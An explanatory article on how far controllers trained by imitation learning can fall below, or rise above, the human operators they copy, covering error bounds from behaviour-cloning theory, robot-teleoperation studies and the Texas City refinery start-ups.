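# Performance guarantees for controllers learned from suboptimal human operators

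## What does it mean for a learner to do at least as well as its operator?

People operate many robots, vehicles and industrial plants. They may steer a robot arm with a joystick, drive a truck, or open and close valves from a control room. Engineers can record what an operator does and train a controller on the recordings, a method called imitation learning or learning from demonstration. It suits tasks whose rules are hard to write down, such as folding a towel or bringing a distillation tower up to temperature.

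Recordings of a human operator capture faults as well as skill, because people hesitate, vary from one day to the next, misread instruments and fall into bad habits. A performance guarantee for a controller trained on these recordings is a mathematical bound on how much worse than the operator it can perform. Every such bound depends on assumptions about the operator, the data and the machine.

The *operator* is the person whose actions the controller copies or has to match. In some experiments, a program stands in for the person. Other names for the operator are expert, demonstrator, teacher and mentor. The *learner* is the trained controller.

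### The control problem

At each step of control, the machine is in some *state*, described by numbers such as temperatures, pressures or joint angles. The controller picks an *action*, such as a valve setting or a motor command. The next state depends on the current state, the action, and disturbances outside anyone's control. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Operators follow policies too, even if they could not write them down.

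Each step earns a score. The *return* is the total score of one run, the *horizon* H is the number of control steps in the run, and J is the return averaged over runs:

J(policy) = average of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H), where r_t is the score at step t.

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, set up the general problem in much the same way, except that they minimize J. They keep the constraints and the data separate from J. A *constraint* is a limit that the machine must not cross whatever the return, such as a maximum temperature. The data are recorded sequences of states and actions.

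The simplest way to use an operator's data is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the operator's action from the state. Its known weakness is *distribution shift*, the difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches in control. Improving on the operator from records alone also requires *coverage*, which means the data must contain the states and actions that a better policy would use.

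In an invented example, an operator starts up a chemical reactor in 200 control steps, so H = 200. The state is the reactor's temperature, pressure and liquid level, and the action sets the heating and the coolant flow. Each step earns between 0 and 0.5 points, depending on how closely the reactor follows its planned heating curve, so no run can score above 100. The operator averages 70 points, or 0.35 per step. The best possible policy would average 95. The reactor also has a temperature limit, which 2% of the operator's runs breach. The points don't reflect the limit, so a run that breaches it can still score well.

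### The floor and its parts

A *performance floor* is a guarantee of this form:

J(learner) ≥ J(operator) − slack, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the same condition for any existing policy used as a baseline. They note that, because of the slack, a learner can satisfy it without improving on the baseline. For the reactor, with a slack of 3 points and δ = 0.05, the learner's average has to reach 67. Over 200 steps, that slack is 0.015 points per step, or 3% of the most a step can earn. With a slack of 70, every learner would meet the condition, because no run scores below zero.

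The guarantee allows up to a 5% chance that an unlucky sample of the operator's data will produce a poor learner. It does not mean that 5% of start-ups may go badly. If a hundred identical plants each recorded their own operator and trained their own learner, we would expect at least 95 of those learners to average 67 or more. Any others would average less than 67, month after month.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, tested their method with this risk in mind. On small simulated problems, they generated a dataset, trained a policy on it and computed that policy's expected return, repeating the whole procedure 100,000 times. They reported the mean over the worst 1% of repetitions as well as the overall mean. In their analysis, the number of examples required of each action in each state grows with 1/slack², so halving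 the slack takes four times the data. That number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so increasing the confidence takes much less additional data than reducing the slack.

### Three yardsticks

A guarantee that a learner does at least as well as its operator compares the learner only with that operator. A learner can meet this guarantee and still perform worse than the best possible policy and violate the constraints.

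Suppose the reactor learner averages exactly 70. It just meets the floor, but it averages 25 points less per run than the best policy. *Regret* is the total return by which a learner falls short of a stated reference policy. Over 100 start-ups, this learner's regret is zero against the operator and 2,500 points against the best policy, so a regret figure is hard to interpret without its reference. Here the reference is usually the operator.

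A guarantee against the best policy implies one against the operator, since no operator does better on average than the best policy. Laroche and colleagues use this step in their analysis. If the data contain every action in every state often enough, the policy that looks best in the data falls short of the true best policy by at most the slack, and therefore falls short of the operator by no more than that. Real operators seldom produce such data, because someone who does much the same thing in the same situation every time leaves most of the alternatives untried.

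Constraints need a separate guarantee. A learner that scores 72 in nine runs out of ten and 52 in the tenth averages 70. If the reactor overheats in every lower-scoring run, the learner still meets the floor but breaches the temperature limit in 10% of runs, five times as often as the operator. A learner that heats very slowly might never breach the limit but average only 40.

Researchers confusingly call the search for a policy that meets the floor "safe policy improvement", where "safe" means protected against a drop in return. Galesloot and colleagues object that a leading method of this type assumes the baseline policy is safe and does not guarantee that the resulting policy is actually safe. In the reactor example, that assumption is false in 2% of runs.

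### Averages, states and single runs

J is an average over runs from the usual starting conditions, so a learner can have a high J and still do very badly in some runs. A learner that scores 75 in 95 runs out of 100 and 15 in the other five averages 72. It beats the operator on J, but a plant manager could reasonably prefer the operator because of the learner's five bad runs.

Under a stronger floor, the learner's expected score from any state onward is at least the operator's minus the slack. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) describes a guarantee of this kind for the method of Laroche and colleagues, which keeps the operator's action probabilities wherever the data are thin. The difference matters in rare situations. If one reactor start-up in 500 resumed half-warm after a power cut, and the learner lost all 70 points there, its overall average would drop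 by only 0.14 points, well within a slack of 3. A floor in every state, with the same slack, would rule out such a learner.

Even that floor applies only to expected scores. Disturbances make scores vary between runs, so no comparable guarantee can hold for every run. Ignoring ties, a perfect copy of the operator's policy would score below the operator in about half of paired runs. A guarantee about individual runs therefore needs a different benchmark, such as a fixed score that 99% of runs must reach.

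### How operators fall short

Every shortfall in the operator lowers J(operator), and therefore the minimum the learner must reach. Whether a learner can make up the shortfall depends on its cause.

A *random error* varies from one occasion to the next and can average out over many examples. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices and four experts each try 100 times to put a mug in a box with a simulated robot hand. Novices who saw the hand in its real shape succeeded in 53% of attempts on average, and the experts in 90%. The novices were also less consistent from one attempt to the next.

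A *systematic error* is a mistake the operator makes consistently in the same situation, so more data of the same kind does not remove it. One example comes from BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion during the start-up of a distillation tower killed 15 people in March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) draws on computer records of 19 start-ups of the unit over five years. In nearly all of them, the operators kept the liquid level on the high side. The high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours, and the low-level alarm for little more than five. The operators knew that letting the level fall too low could damage the furnace, but appeared unaware that a high level was also dangerous. A controller trained on ten times as many of these start-ups would only have learned the same bias more precisely.

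People often move slowly when they operate robots remotely. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) treats slow human demonstrations as the main reason that cloned policies are slow, and notes that researchers commonly speed up their published robot videos by 2 to 10 times. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the paths of the recorded motions but changed their timing to match the pace of people who moved a gripper by hand. With a motion controller built for the faster pace, the robot stacked cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded just as often, in 29 of 30 trials. A policy trained only on the shortest quarter of the demonstrations succeeded in just 9 of 30. Slowness counts as a shortfall only if it lowers the return, which it doesn't when the return measures only whether the cups end up stacked.

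### Limits of the control interface

Some operators know what to do but cannot do it with the controls they have. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, distinguish these constrained operators from noisy or unskilled ones. They collected pick-and-place demonstrations with a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time. A behaviour-cloned policy reproduced the segmented motion and took 100 seconds per trial. A learner that used the demonstrations only to judge progress towards the goal, and then practised with all axes free, took 12 seconds. The cloned policy matched its operator but took about eight times as long as the arm needed. The faster method requires a task with a clear end state, so that progress is well defined.

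*DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the interface alone matters. Ten people new to all three interfaces did the same five tasks with the same robot arm and hand. Each participant used all three, in an order that rotated between participants: pushing the arm by a handle, steering it with a handheld phone, and moving their own arm in front of a camera.

| Task | Arm pushed by a handle | Handheld phone | Camera tracking |
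|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling out a Jenga block | 94% (10.5 s) | 69% (49.8 s) | 44% (35.5 s) |
| Unplugging a USB connector | 95% (5.9 s) | 81% (10.4 s) | 39% (17.8 s) |
| Turning a tray and moving a cube | 96% (8.4 s) | 85% (22.0 s) | 50% (47.1 s) |
| Erasing a whiteboard | 91% (13.9 s) | 56% (39.1 s) | 0% |
| Typing three keys | 71% (6.6 s) | 32% (17.5 s) | 0% |

*Share of attempts that succeeded, with the mean time of the successful ones, from Kim and colleagues.*

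The researchers designed the handle themselves, and participants had only a minute to practise each task. Even so, the same people erased the board in 90% of attempts with the handle and in none with camera tracking. An engineer who had only the camera-tracking records could easily blame the operators for the failures.

These differences affect the learned policy. In *Hand2Robot*, Akash, Nag and colleagues (2026) asked three adults without experience of such devices to demonstrate placing a cube in a bowl, 20 times per interface, and trained a separate policy on each set of demonstrations. Policies trained on demonstrations with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller, succeeded in 45.6% of trials, and those from a virtual-reality controller in 12.2%. Policies succeeded in 86.7% of trials when participants used their own hands and software converted the video into robot motions. Every participant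 used their own hands last, so practice favoured that condition. However, practice cannot explain why the virtual-reality controller, which came second, did worse than the SpaceMouse, which came first. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study had only three participants and one task.

Other motions are awkward through almost any interface. Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues point out in *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) that a robot can hold an exact orientation or turn its wrist through several full revolutions, while a person struggles with both. They took 200 existing human demonstrations of fitting a nut over a peg in simulation, inserted an automatic move to a fixed viewpoint above the peg, and kept the 165 that still succeeded. Policies that learned to trigger this move succeeded in 53% of episodes, compared with 37% for policies trained on demonstrations without it.

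### Missing information and unsafe habits

An operator can also act sensibly on bad information. Sixteen minutes before the Texas City explosion, the level indicator read about 7.9 feet, but the liquid stood at 158 feet. The reading had been falling, as the operator expected while the tower warmed up, even though the real level was rising. The backup alarm failed, and dirt had made the sight glass unreadable. A learner with the same instruments would have had no better grounds for acting. In robotics, the causes of bad information are more ordinary. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) lists poor depth perception and misaligned camera views, which lead to overcorrection, failed grasps and stalled motions.

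Giving the operator a better view can improve the operator's performance without helping the learner. When Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced the picture of the robot hand with dots and highlighted only the thumb and index finger, novices' success rose from 53% to 73%. Policies that observed the scene as a cloud of 3D points reached 46.3% with these demonstrations, lower than with those from either other novice group. Policies that observed the same dots as the operator did best with these demonstrations, reaching 57.3%. An operator may respond to cues that are missing from the learner's sensor data, and those responses look like noise to the learner.

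Unsafe habits are practices that cross a limit but usually cause no harm. In 15 of the 19 Texas City start-ups, the operators filled the tower beyond the range of its level gauge, although the written procedure called for a 50% reading. They did so to control swings in the level that could have damaged the furnace. Pressure exceeded its alarm setting in 14 start-ups. All but one of the 19, including the one that ended in the accident, crossed at least one of these limits. According to the CSB, the refinery treated none of the 18 earlier start-ups as abnormal. If the refinery's own judgement had been used to score a learner, one that copied those start-ups would have met the requirement to do at least as well as its operators.

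## How far can a copied controller fall below the operator it copies?

A controller copied from the Texas City start-ups would be guaranteed to match its operators only if the copy were perfect. Real copies make mistakes, and a small mistake can put the machine in a state that does not appear in the operators' records. The resulting loss in performance depends largely on the length of the run and on whether the machine recovers.

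### From recordings to a controller

Behaviour cloning starts with n recorded runs, which contain the state and the operator's action at every step, but no scores. An engineer then chooses a *policy class*, the set of policies that training may pick from, such as all those a given neural network can represent with different weights. Training searches the class for the policy that best predicts the recorded actions. The simplest measure of failure is the share of steps on which the policy's action differs from the operator's. After training, the policy replaces the operator.

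For the reactor, 50 recorded start-ups of 200 steps each give 10,000 examples. Suppose the learner predicts 99.9% of the operator's actions correctly, but in one start-up it opens the coolant valve too late. The temperature climbs higher than the operator ever allowed, so the records contain no example of how to bring it down. The learner's next action is a guess, and a bad guess can push the temperature higher still. Researchers call this *compounding error*. The 99.9% accuracy does not capture this risk because it covers only the states that the operator visited. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in control.

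### One mistake and the rest of the run

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded how far a copied controller's score can fall below the operator's. The simplest version of their bound covers a deterministic operator, one who always takes the same action in the same state. Let ε be the controller's error rate per step, averaged over the states in the operator's runs, and let each step earn between 0 and 1 point.

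Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the operator would have done, so it visits the same states. A run of H steps contains Hε mistakes on average, which means that at most a fraction Hε of runs contain any mistake at all. At worst, a mistake costs the whole run, and a run is worth at most H points. The average loss is therefore at most Hε × H:

J(operator) − J(learner) ≤ H²ε.

A step of the reactor's start-up earns at most 0.5 points, which halves the bound. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the learner can fall up to 0.5 × 200² × 0.001 = 20 points below the operator. Up to 20% of start-ups contain a mistake, and each such start-up can lose up to 100 points, which gives the same limit. The operator averages 70 points, so the bound guarantees the learner an average of only 50.

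If each mistake affected the score only on the step where it happened, the loss would be 0.1 points. The other 19.9 points come from assuming that the reactor never recovers from a mistake. With the same error rate and score per step, the loss over a 400-step start-up could be 80 points.

The loss reaches the full 20 points only if the mistakes also come early. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) sketches the case where mistakes come at a steady rate. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and spoils the H − t + 1 steps from t onward. For the reactor, summing over t gives an expected loss of about 9.4 points.

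Ross and Bagnell gave an example with three states in which a learner with error rate ε loses about H²ε. However, Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would never have that error rate in the example, because a single recorded run is enough to copy the operator perfectly. The example therefore shows how much a learner can lose at a given error rate, but not how low the error rate can go with limited data.

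### A floor measured from the operator

This argument applies to any operator's policy, optimal or not, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) states explicitly. For an operator who averages 40 points on the reactor, the same error rate guarantees the copy only 20. Reducing ε to zero would raise that guarantee to 40 and no further. A copy may do better than its operator, as the next section explains, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

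The same reasoning applies to the temperature limit. The operator breaches it in 2% of start-ups, and the learner makes a mistake in up to 20%. The learner could therefore breach it in up to 22%, even if its records include no reactor fault that the operator failed to handle.

### Scoring whole runs with log loss

The H² bound led many researchers to conclude that copying from records is a poor method for long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the dependence on horizon disappears with a different training loss and a different proof. The loss they used, *log loss*, is −log p, where p is the probability the policy gave to the action the operator took. It is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Summed over a run, the loss equals the negative logarithm of the probability of all the operator's actions in that run, so training selects the policy that makes the whole recorded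 runs most likely.

The older analysis bounds the share of wrong steps and then multiplies by H, in case every mistake falls in a different run. Foster and colleagues directly bound the share of runs that contain any mistake. This share is the same whether we follow the operator's runs and check the learner's actions, or follow the learner's runs and check the operator's, because the two behave identically until they first disagree. The proof therefore needs no extra factor for the move from the operator's states to the learner's. For a deterministic operator, with probability at least 1 − δ,

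J(operator) − J(learner) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n.

Here R is the highest score a run can get, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and n is the number of recorded runs. H does not appear in the formula.

Suppose the reactor's engineers choose among a million policies and set δ = 0.05. With R = 100, the bound is about 14,000/n, so a slack of 3 points requires roughly 4,700 recorded start-ups. If the controller acted ten times as often and the total score stayed the same, this bound would still require 4,700, but the older bound would require ten times as many start-ups as before. Most plants could not record nearly enough start-ups for either bound. At the Texas City pace of 19 start-ups in five years, 4,700 would take more than 1,200 years.

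The bound rests on these assumptions:

- The policy class contains the operator's exact policy.
- The score of every run lies between 0 and R. If each step can earn a full point, R equals H and the loss can still grow in proportion to the horizon.
- The class does not grow with the horizon. This holds if one policy serves at every step. If the learner has to fit a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows in proportion to H. With a full point available per step, the H² returns.

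Foster and colleagues tested the prediction using trained neural networks as operators. The learners had the same architecture, so the policy class contained the operator, and scores were scaled to keep R fixed. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the loss did not rise significantly with the horizon. It did rise in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complex policy and therefore a larger class.

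### Operators outside the policy class

A human operator's policy is unlikely to be in the class. If the best policy in the class still errs on a fraction ε′ of steps, a controller trained by counting wrong actions can lose an extra RHε′, and more data will not reduce that loss. For the reactor, an ε′ of 0.1% brings back the possible 20-point loss. Foster and colleagues recover a bound without H only under a stricter definition of closeness to the operator, which compares the probabilities of whole runs.

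How the learner's error grows with the horizon depends on how we measure the distance between its runs and the operator's. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) compares two common measures. Under KL divergence, the error from limited data grows with the horizon, but the error from a policy class that lacks the operator's policy does not. Under the squared Hellinger distance, which Foster and colleagues use, the reverse holds for a policy shared across steps.

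The mismatch often arises because the operator notices cues that are missing from the log. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, studies cases where such missing variables influence both the action and the outcome. In his airline pricing example, ticket prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a model trained without dates can predict that higher prices increase sales.

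### Inconsistent operators

For operators who do not always take the same action in the same state, the bound of Foster and colleagues gains a term that depends on a variance σ². Leaving out constants, the loss is at most

√(σ² × log(|Π| / δ) / n) + R × log(n) × log(|Π| / δ) / n.

The variance σ² measures how much the operator's varying choices affect the final score. An operator who switches at random between two equally good valve sequences has a σ² of zero, even if the records look erratic. If one sequence leads to an average of 90 points and the other to 50, and the operator picks each half the time, every choice moves the expected score 20 points from its mean of 70, so σ² is 400.

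When this term dominates, halving the loss takes four times as many runs instead of about twice. Foster and colleagues also proved that, in general, no learner can avoid this slower rate, even one that can question the operator during practice.

Here the controller is compared with the operator's actual average score, including slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder target, the score the operator would reach without slips. In the paper's model, the operator takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and a random one with probability η, and the machine carries out the random actions as well as logging them. The number of recorded runs needed to reach this target then contains the factor (1 − η)^−(H+2), which no method that uses only recordings can avoid in general.

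For a 200-step start-up, this factor is about 7.6 if the operator slips on 1% of steps, and about 32,000 at 5%. At the higher rate, almost every start-up includes at least one slip. The result holds even if the learner is given the frequency and form of the slips. It does not contradict the log-loss bound, because regret is defined against a different reference in each. If the learner can query the same fallible operator about the states the learner reaches, the number of runs it needs grows only with H².

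### How little data could be enough?

These bounds describe particular training methods. Rajaraman and colleagues looked for a limit that applies to every method. They considered tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, and up to one point per step. For any learner, they proved, there is a task on which its average loss is at least of the order of

|S| × H² / n.

This limit holds even if the operator is deterministic, and even if the learner spends its n runs practising and asking the operator for the right action. In a state that never came up in those runs, the learner knows neither what the operator would do nor where each action leads. The researchers built tasks in which a wrong guess in such a state ruins the rest of the run. Behaviour cloning reaches the limit, up to a constant factor, so no other method can do much better on the hardest tasks.

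We can apply this to the reactor by dividing temperature, pressure and liquid level into ten bands each, which gives 1,000 states. Ignoring the constant, a slack of 3 points then requires about 6.7 million start-ups. The log-loss bound gave 4,700 because the two results rest on different assumptions about the operator. Rajaraman and colleagues allow the operator's rule to change at every step and the actions in neighbouring states to be unrelated. If the operator follows one rule throughout, with five possible actions in each state, the log-loss bound gives about 430,000. It falls to 4,700 only if the engineers can narrow the operator's rule to a million candidates in advance.

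Even with only two candidate policies, Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states and two actions where every learner's loss is at least on the order of H/n. Knowing how the machine responds to each action helps more. For deterministic operators, this knowledge let Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the H² factor to H^1.5. A later section discusses using models of the machine.

### Continuous actions

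Valve positions and motor torques can take any value in a range. If the operator sets a valve to 41.2% and the learner sets it to 41.3%, the learner has made a mistake by the definition used so far. It will make one at almost every step, so the error rate ε will be close to 1 and the H²ε bound will be useless.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that more data may not help a learner match an operator's actions exactly. Suppose the operator follows a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another without steep jumps. From n exact examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the rule on average, but its chance of matching the rule exactly can remain zero. Log loss does not solve this for a deterministic operator, because its guarantee also depends on matching actions exactly. It is more useful to measure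 how far the learner's action is from the operator's and how that difference affects the machine.

One might expect a stable machine to absorb small differences. Simchowitz and colleagues assume a strong form of stability, in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially with time. It holds both when the machine runs by itself and when the operator controls it. The operator is deterministic and responds smoothly to the state. They nevertheless constructed tasks in which the learner's loss in control is at least a constant times

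1.05^H × (error on the operator's runs),

up to a ceiling set by how sharply the learned policy can respond to changes in the state. For 200 steps, 1.05^H is about 17,000. The result covers every training method that uses only the recordings, even one that also sees the scores. It applies when the learned policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and adds the same randomness, if any, in every state.

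### Two machines that look the same

The proof relies on two machines that the recordings cannot tell apart. Each has two state variables, x and y. In the recordings, the operator's control keeps x at zero once the run is under way, so the learner can see how to respond to y but not how to respond to x. Let a be the strength of its response to x. With one choice of the construction's parameters, and with the operator's response to y copied correctly, x changes at each step as follows:

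- machine A: next x = (1.2 + a) × x
- machine B: next x = (−0.95 + a) × x

A deviation shrinks only if its per-step multiplier lies between −1 and 1. This requires a to be below −0.2 on machine A and above −0.05 on machine B, so no single value works on both. The operator of A uses −1.2 and the operator of B uses 0.95. Each value returns the deviation to zero in one step on the operator's own machine but more than doubles it at every step on the other. The best compromise, −0.125, lets the deviation grow by 7.5% per step on both machines, or about 1,400-fold in 100 steps.

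Without a controller, both machines would settle down. On machine A, y pushes x back towards zero, but the operator's response to y cancels this push, and a faithful copy cancels it too. The operator compensates by also responding to x, but the records don't include that response. The first deviation comes from runs that start in another region, where the right action follows a complicated curve and any imprecision leaves x slightly away from zero.

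In simulations of a machine that is stable on its own, the loss in control performance rose during training while the prediction error on held-out recordings fell, so an engineer who watched only the prediction error would have thought the policy was improving. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the machine's stability then kept errors from growing.

The result is worse for machines that are unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks with sufficiently many state variables in which the loss grows like 2^H over a horizon of H steps. This holds for every learner that has only the operator's recordings, even if its policy can take any form. Both results concern the hardest tasks, and many real tasks are easier. In Foster and colleagues' experiment with a simulated walker, which had continuous actions, the loss did not grow with the horizon.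 Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the recorded states are sufficiently spread out and the operator stabilises the machine.

### Action chunks and low-level control

With *action chunking*, the learner observes the state, then carries out a sequence of several actions before observing it again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual explanation for its success, which is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, give a different explanation, based on stability. During a chunk, the learner cannot react wrongly to a deviation in x, so a stable machine has time to damp it.

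If the learned policy plans long enough chunks of actions, its squared deviation from the operator's path is provably at most a constant times its squared prediction error on the recordings, whatever the horizon. This requires the machine to be stable without feedback from the learner, and the learned policy to stabilise the explicit or implicit simulation of the machine that it uses to plan its chunks. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the machine and the policy, so short chunks can be enough. Longer ones add little and delay the response to real disturbances.

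The learner has to carry out the whole chunk of predicted actions. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate, whereas predicting further ahead made little difference. But chunking severely hurt performance on a simulated running robot that had no stabilising controller.

Low-level control can supply the missing stability. In many robot arms, the learner outputs a target position and a fast conventional controller moves the arm there. In the reactor, the learner could set a target temperature and leave the coolant valve to an ordinary temperature controller. The learner then controls a stable machine, so the proof for action chunks can apply. Low-level control is not enough by itself, because the 1.05^H result applies to machines that are already stable.

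### Noise during data collection

If the machine is unstable without control, the recordings have to be made differently. Zhang and colleagues add small random disturbances to the operator's actions before they reach the machine, but log the actions the operator intended. The log then shows how the operator corrects the resulting deviations. In the two-machine example, the disturbances would move x away from zero, and the log would include the operator's response.

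If noise disturbs half the recorded runs and the other half are undisturbed, the squared deviation from the operator's path provably grows at most in proportion to the horizon times the squared prediction error. The proof requires a smooth machine, smooth policies, and an operator who can bring the machine back after a disturbance. The noise need not move the machine in every direction. It has the most effect in the directions where the learner's errors would grow fastest, so those directions get the most examples. The undisturbed runs matter because noise shifts the average path, and a learner trained only on disturbed runs can retain an error that no amount of data removes.

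In one simulated running task, the disturbances reached about 0.4 on an action scale from −1 to 1. Training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic, but training on the intended actions improved performance. Across the running tasks, disturbing the operator and training on the intended actions worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the operator, such as DAgger (covered in a later section). The operators in these experiments were trained programs, whereas a human may correct a disturbance late or not at all. A plant manager may also refuse to let anyone disturb the valves during a live start-up. Zhang and colleagues caution that random noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

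### Rounding actions into bins

Many recent robot policies turn continuous actions into discrete ones, for instance by rounding each motor command to the nearest of a fixed set of values. Exact matches are then possible again, and so is training with log loss. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, worked out what the rounding costs. For an inconsistent operator, and leaving out constants, the loss is at most

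H × √(log(|Π| / δ) / n) + H² × (average rounding error).

The second term has the same H² as Ross and Bagnell's bound, but with the rounding error in place of the error rate. The bound requires a stable machine and a policy whose action probabilities change gradually with the state. A deterministic policy meets the second condition only if its action stays constant over small changes of state. For deterministic operators, Cao and Xie prove a similar bound under a weaker condition, which evenly spaced bins can satisfy if the operator's actions do not change too steeply with the state.

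Bins that a neural network learns from the data can fail badly, even when their average rounding error on the operator's runs is tiny. Cao and Xie constructed a stable system in which a policy rounded to such bins loses a fixed share of the return per step, even with unlimited data. Evenly spaced bins limit the rounding error everywhere, including in states that the operator never visited, but they still leave a loss that more recordings cannot remove. For deterministic operators, the lower limit on the loss is of the order of H × (1/n + rounding error), so once n is large enough, only finer bins help.

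## Why does a copy sometimes control better than the operator?

Since the 1960s, researchers have trained copies that controlled a machine better than the people who supplied the recordings, an outcome they call the *clean-up effect*. No bound on behaviour cloning guarantees this improvement, but it can occur when the operator's mistakes are random, because a copy can learn the usual action and leave out the lapses.

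### Early copies that beat their operators

The first account comes from pole balancing, where an operator pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. In 1969, Chambers and Michie gave a person's recorded pushes to a program called BOXES, which divided the possible states into boxes and, in each box, always pushed in the direction the person had favoured there. A person's choices vary even in the same situation, and a single wrong push can end the run. Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* quotes the pair's explanation that the human's errors were "averaged out".

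Decision trees, which choose an action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, can have a similar effect. *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) describes an experiment in which three people each flew the same plan 30 times on a flight simulator and produced about 90,000 logged events. Sammut and his colleagues built separate trees for each pilot and pruned branches that contributed little. The resulting autopilots flew very smoothly, apparently because pruning had removed traces of the pilots' inattention and the corrections that followed.

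In *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, Michie and Camacho (1994) reported copies that flew a simulated F-16 "under tighter control than the human". They published a correction on behavioural cloning in *AI Magazine* 16(2) (1995). In a later paper, Camacho gave the clearest numbers for the effect and acknowledged that the 1994 experiments had revealed a lack of robustness.

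In *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, Camacho and Brazdil (2001) used 90 level left turns that Camacho had flown by instruments alone. They trained the copies on half of the turns with two tree-learning programs, C4.5 and CART.

| Pilot | Altitude | Climb rate | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 ft | 194 ft/min | 0.71° |
| Copy built with C4.5 | 34 ft | 94 ft/min | 0.5° |
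| Copy built with CART | 14 ft | 104 ft/min | 0.4° |

*Mean deviation from the target on the turns held back from training, from Camacho and Brazdil.*

The CART copy was steadier than the human on all three measures, and the C4.5 copy was steadier on two. Both copies had a built-in delay that imitated human reaction time, so quicker reactions do not explain the improvement. The evidence comes from only one pilot and one manoeuvre.

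Other researchers found the effect in slower tasks. Urbančič and Bratko's copies outperformed their trainers on a simulated container crane, but according to Sammut they could not cope with much variation in the starting conditions. Kerr and Kibira copied a person who assigned workers to stations on a telephone production line. The copy was trained on 200 shifts and did at least as well as the person on 25 simulated shifts with random variations. Earlier, in 1963, Edward Bowman fitted rules to managers' past production decisions. He argued that experienced managers lose more through inconsistency than through bias, so a rule fitted to their average behaviour could outperform them.

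### How often the effect appears

By the mid-1990s, researchers had seen copies outperform their operators in every type of task they had tried, but Bratko, in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, says this happened only occasionally. He adds that the methods did not guarantee a successful copy from given data. Suc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, report that typically well below 50% of the trained controllers were successful.

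The successes therefore involved some selection. Sammut's group, for example, kept pruning each tree until it could no longer control the plane, then chose the smallest version that still could. Such testing requires a simulator or a machine on which failures are acceptable. An engineer who has only recordings cannot tell which of several copies controls well.

A successful copy may also control the machine differently from its operator. One of Bratko's students made two careful ten-second recordings of himself balancing a simulated pole, and a learning program turned them into several working controllers. He and another student had earlier spent about a week trying to write a controller by hand and failed. The copy that Bratko examined reversed the force on the cart about five times as often as the student did, which could wear out the motor on a real cart.

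### How random errors cancel

Suppose the reactor's operator must choose the one right valve setting out of four. The operator picks the right setting 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. A copy that samples from these frequencies is also right 70% of the time, but a copy that always picks the most frequent setting is right every time.

Even rare slips matter a great deal when one can ruin a run. An operator who slips on 1% of steps completes only 13% of 200-step start-ups without a slip.

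The copy first has to identify the most frequent action. With n examples from the same state, the chance that some wrong setting comes up at least as often as the right one is at most

3 × (1 − (√0.7 − √0.1)²)^n ≈ 3 × 0.73^n.

For 20 examples, this is about 0.5%. An operator who picks the right setting 30% of the time and each wrong one 23.3% of the time would still produce a perfect copy given enough examples, but the same formula requires about 1,500 examples in that state for the same confidence.

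Some of the states that matter may be rare in the records, because a copy that never slips regularly reaches states that the operator reaches only after a long series of correct actions. This explains why Sriraman and colleagues found that data requirements grow exponentially.

For continuous actions, training often minimises the squared error, which makes the copy predict the operator's average action in each state. If the operator's actions scatter evenly around the right one, their average is right. But if a robot's operator passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the average action drives the robot into it.

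### When the usual action is wrong

Averaging does not remove a systematic error. If the operator always opens the valve late, both the sampling copy and the copy that takes the most frequent action open it late.

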